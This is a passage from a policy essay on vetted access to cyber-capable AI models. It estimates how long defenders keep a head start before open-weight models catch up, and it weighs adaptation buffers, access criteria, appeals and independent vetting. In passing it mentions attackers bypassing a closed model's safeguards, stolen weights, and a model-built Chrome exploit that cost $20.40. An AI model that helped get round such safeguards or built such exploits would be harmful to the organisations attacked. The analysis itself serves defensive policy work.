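| Defenders | Access from | Head start before GLM-5.3 | Left after 47 days (browser) | Left after 130 days (business software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners of April | 7 April | 143 days | 96 days | 13 days |
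| Glasswing partners of June | 2 June | 87 days | 40 days | −43 days |
| Applicants of October | 6 October | −39 days | −86 days | −169 days |

The times allowed for finding flaws and installing updates are guesses, so only the rough pattern is reliable. The April partners had plenty of time to secure a browser but almost none to secure software that their customers are slow to update. The June partners were already too late to secure that slowly updated software.

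Real fixing times are probably longer than the two-week average, which can only include flaws that somebody patched. By November, maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws reported from Anthropic's open-source scans. Fixing also slows when everyone has to do it at once. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain during Black October.

The work is still useful when the number is negative, because attackers with an equivalent model have to find each flaw themselves, and they will miss many that defenders can fix in the meantime.

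Attackers can also work backwards from a published fix, which took as little as 12 hours in the Firefox tests with GLM-5.3. A hospital that installs an update after 90 days is therefore exposed for most of that time, no matter how early the software's maker had Mythos. Mozilla now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, which helps every Firefox user without giving any of them access to a restricted model.

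### What would change the dates

The estimate assumes that open models would catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly as they had caught up with earlier models. AISI warned against relying on this assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the lag had instead been the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025, open models would have caught up between 7 October and 7 February, and the October applicants would have been just in time or up to four months early.

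In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. Opening applications in October was reasonable on that forecast. October turned out to be too late for exploit-building, although the forecast was about many companies and only one Chinese model has caught up in that area so far.

The result also depends on which skill is measured. On Epoch AI's broader cyber index, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have gained an equivalent for general security work between 7 October and 7 November, and the October applicants would have been barely on time.

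The admission dates are also approximate. Anthropic said at the launch that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, so their head start was longer than the table shows. The June partners' head start was shorter than shown because they first had to meet security requirements. Organisations that applied on 6 October had to wait for a decision, which Anthropic currently aims to make within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. Anthropic says customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval, so some of them probably could not start before late October.

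Attackers gain these capabilities sooner if a competitor releases a similar closed model and they can bypass its safeguards. Against an attacker who could bypass those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the April partners had a head start of only about two weeks, and the June partners were about six weeks behind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers cyberattack skills a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any strong enough general model will probably be able to attack networks, whether or not its developer intends it.

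Theft can eliminate defenders' head start, but only against the thief and anyone the thief shares the model with. If Bloomberg's account of the Discord group is accurate, its members had Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. The length of the head start therefore depends on the attacker, and is zero against a state that steals the weights immediately and 143 days against a criminal who waits for a free download.

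A competitor's model can also help defenders. People OpenAI verified for GPT-5.5 in May had a model similar to Mythos Preview three to four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A freelance researcher who went to OpenAI in the spring was much better off than one who waited for Anthropic to open Mythos to applicants in the autumn.

The head start in OpenAI's original programme is easier to measure because AISI tested both GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5.2. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. GLM-5.2, which CAISI says was released on 16 June, performed about as well on AISI's separate tasks. The earliest members therefore had a head start of 131 days, close to the 143 days for Glasswing's April partners.

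Approved members get a new head start with each new model. The October applicants got Mythos 5.1, which is stronger than Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5.2 would appear between 9 March and 9 June 2027. Members who were already approved in November have until then to find flaws that older models miss. In the long run, being enrolled when the next model comes out matters more than having joined early for the last one.

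Some defenders lose part of this time because OpenAI admits approved customers in stages. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that only select Daybreak Red customers got the model on 5 November and that the rest would follow over the coming weeks. A team that waits six weeks could lose more than a third of a four-month head start.

Defenders usually learn the date on which attackers gain a capability only after it has passed. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about 20 days after the weights came out. Anyone planning ahead should therefore use the early end of the range.

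### Adaptation buffers

Defenders without access also gain some time, because they can learn from a restricted model's existence what attackers will soon be able to do. The policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It starts when a capability appears in the most advanced models and ends when the capability becomes widely available, and society can use it to prepare.

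Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, protecting weights and building safeguards. She argues that this cannot work for long because any level of ability soon becomes cheap to reproduce. A task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to nuclear weapons needing less uranium every year, until the authorities have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

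Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as more companies develop them, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore urge societies to also reduce the harm a capability would do once it has spread.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying a capability's spread for a limited time and forecasting it earlier. Vetted access can do some of both. By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept competitors from training their own models on its answers, and by announcing it in April, Anthropic warned hospitals and power companies of what was coming. But it could not stop other developers from building an equally good model independently, so the buffer ended when the first open-weight developer caught up.

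Much of the preparation Toner suggests does not require access to a restricted model. She mentions teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats, helping them change their security practices and planning for recovery after a major attack, though she stresses that she is not a security expert. Organisations outside Glasswing could have used the summer to install updates faster and test their backups. The complaint that outsiders faced the threat without the tool is therefore somewhat exaggerated, but it is still fair for small organisations, which often also lack the staff for this work.

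Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. AISI's measurements support the first worry, since the lag shrank by two to three months within about a year. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* is more pessimistic and argues that defenders may not keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers.

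Four months may be enough for a company that patches its own software and sends out updates automatically, but not for a water utility that can rarely shut down its equipment. The utility would probably gain more from disconnecting that equipment from the internet than from searching it for flaws it cannot fix in time.

### How many defenders get access

In its June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if this means only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were 0.1 per cent of that total, and OpenAI's "thousands" of security professionals would be between 1 and 5 per cent.

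These percentages are rough because one company counts organisations and the other counts people, but the gap is so large that it would remain under any reasonable way of counting. The announcement also refers to "millions" of vulnerable organisations and developers, so even if Anthropic reached everyone in its estimate, many who need protection would not have access.

To admit 200,000 applicants within six months, a developer would have to approve about 1,100 a day. That is probably possible with identity checks that software can mostly handle, such as those for Daybreak Blue. It is not possible with Anthropic's review of contracts, certificates and test reports for Red Team Access, because that review is already taking longer than the company's target.

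Security products can reach more organisations because the developer vets the vendor instead of every customer. A vendor with 20,000 customers would reach a hundred times as many organisations as Glasswing had members. Ten such vendors could cover the low end of Anthropic's estimate if their customers didn't overlap.

The customers would get much less than members of a vetted programme, though. If a hospital's alert tool runs on Mythos, its staff can sort alerts better, but they cannot ask the model about a strange file or a badly configured network. Claude Security is more flexible because it scans any code the customer owns. Anthropic charges only its usual token prices for scans, but the customer needs an Enterprise plan, which a small clinic is unlikely to have.

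Free scans have reached few projects directly. Anthropic had sent reports to 680 open-source projects by early November, OSS Scanner started with 116 applications, and OpenAI's Patch the Planet has examined 65 codebases. The total is at most 861 projects, because some may be counted more than once.

However, counting projects understates the benefit when the software is widely used. OpenAI has reported 304 critical findings in the Linux kernel to its maintainers, with proposed patches, according to The Indian Express. One of these patches could protect hospitals, banks and water companies that have never heard of Daybreak. The Vanguard USA cites an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company was doing such work for free, using a significant amount of its best computing power.

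Free scans can therefore close much of the gap for shared software, as long as maintainers have time to fix what the scans find. They don't help with a company's private code or help a team that is under attack. Those defenders need a model they can question directly, and among Anthropic's tiers only Defense Access could plausibly admit them in large numbers. Public models also help, and trusted security teams could get more out of a weaker model by using the tools Anthropic built for Glasswing's partners, which it has offered to share on request.

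### Criteria, refusals and appeals

Anthropic now has the clearest published criteria, while an applicant to OpenAI has to guess what makes someone valuable to the "cybersecurity ecosystem". Glasswing was much less fair in this respect, because Anthropic did not explain its selection rule in detail until it announced the second group.

Both companies do worse when they turn someone down. Under its rules, Anthropic promises applicants a decision or a request for more information, but not reasons. It recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence, but that advice is hard to follow without knowing what was missing. Anthropic also judges the new application itself, and its rules mention no appeal to anyone else.

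Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It has to be able to act quickly when someone steals an account. But a testing firm that loses access by mistake during a client's project needs a way to get it back. Someone other than the original reviewer could hear an appeal while access stays off, which would give a real attacker no extra time.

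Identity checks exclude some honest people. Anthropic requires individuals to present a physical government ID, not a photocopy, so a researcher whose passport is at an embassy may have to wait. A more common problem is that many security researchers publish under pseudonyms. Anthropic wants the name on an applicant's evidence to match the person it is verifying, so a bug hunter credited with 50 discoveries under an online name may struggle to connect them to her passport. The company could let her prove she controls the account where she published them.

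O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes a head start for some defenders but objects that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects those companies depend on cannot afford such contracts. The criticism is fair for the higher tiers but weaker for Defense Access, which a maintainer can get with a cheap subscription.

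The subscription is often the smallest expense. Red Team Access may also require certified testers, managed devices and background checks. A team of 75 can spread these costs, but for a firm of two they may outweigh the benefit. Anthropic's examples of accreditations include British and American government schemes, so a good firm in Brazil may have fewer ways to qualify. A credit in the public CVE catalogue is the fairest of Anthropic's options because it depends mainly on skill. Under rules that exclude people by nationality, like the US order of June, those people have no way to qualify.

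Early access also gave some security companies an advantage over their competitors. Glasswing's launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. They could work with Mythos Preview for months before smaller competitors could apply for a Mythos model. In June, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) described selective access as a way for AI companies to control their most cyber-capable models "while still commercializing them". In August, Anthropic began helping its partners build Mythos 5 into their products.

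Starting with these vendors made sense because they already protect many organisations. But a start-up with a better scanner may lose customers just because a competitor can advertise Mythos. Anthropic has reduced the problem by letting any approved organisation apply to offer a defensive product, with a decision in about a week. It could go further by giving all approved vendors each new model on the same day.

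### Open weights by the same standard

Anyone can download GLM-5.3 without showing a passport, holding a certificate or waiting for a decision. Its MIT licence lets them use and change the model, even in a commercial product. This open release is much fairer than Red Team Access to freelance testers, new firms and researchers in countries that a developer distrusts.

Some defenders still lack the hardware to run open models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at half a byte per parameter its weights need 160 gigabytes, ten times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. That is much less than Kimi K3 needs, and a small company might be able to afford the hardware. Renting is cheaper still for teams that can send their data to a hosting company. AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models always solved.

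Skill excludes more people than price does. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit. The work took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. That person knew which flaws to choose and how to tell whether the exploit worked. A town's only IT administrator could afford the $20.40 but probably lacks those skills.

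A skilled criminal can run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 for the same price as a defender, and the victims of an attack may never have applied for vetted access. A clinic that cannot run the model gets no direct help from its release, while attackers get a better tool. Under vetted access, the clinic is still at risk if the admitted vendors don't fix its software in time, but they have a chance to do so first. Open weights are fairer to skilled defenders whom the companies reject, while vetted access may be fairer to people who depend on others for their security.

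### Who should do the vetting

Developers currently write the criteria for access, judge the applicants and sell to those they accept. Shevlane and Anthropic have both suggested giving independent bodies a role, and several kinds of organisation could take over part of the work.

Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST and Britain's CHECK, two schemes that assess security-testing firms, as evidence when vetting firms. Developers could agree to accept a single credential, so that a testing firm would prove its competence once instead of separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and every later developer. However, the credential would not show that a client had authorised a particular test, and one mistaken approval would give a criminal access to several companies' models.

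Sector groups are better placed to vouch for small organisations. Health-ISAC, for example, could confirm which of its members are hospitals and who runs their security, so a developer could admit many hospitals through one agreement. This would suit defensive access, where the main question is whether the applicant is real. It would not help freelance researchers who belong to no group, and a group might be reluctant to turn away members who pay its fees.

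Governments have intelligence about foreign agencies and front companies that no private body can match. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that government control can become very demanding. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas open weights are a file anyone can copy.

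This argument is strong against asking governments to stop a capability from spreading altogether. It is much weaker against a government check on a few hundred people who want to attack power grids with a hosted model, because the developer can enforce the government's decision by refusing access. Checking every user of Defense Access would be excessive and would probably use up much of the head start.

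Speed is a problem for any new institution, which could easily take longer than four to seven months to set up. Existing bodies could start sooner if each handled the part it knows best, with accreditation bodies judging skill and sector groups confirming who their members are. The developer would have to handle most of the monitoring and emergency withdrawal, because it runs the model and can act at once.

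An independent panel could start by hearing appeals. It would review only disputed cases instead of 1,100 applications a day, and it would not delay anyone the developer had already approved. If it published its decisions without naming the applicants, later applicants could learn what the vaguer criteria mean in practice.
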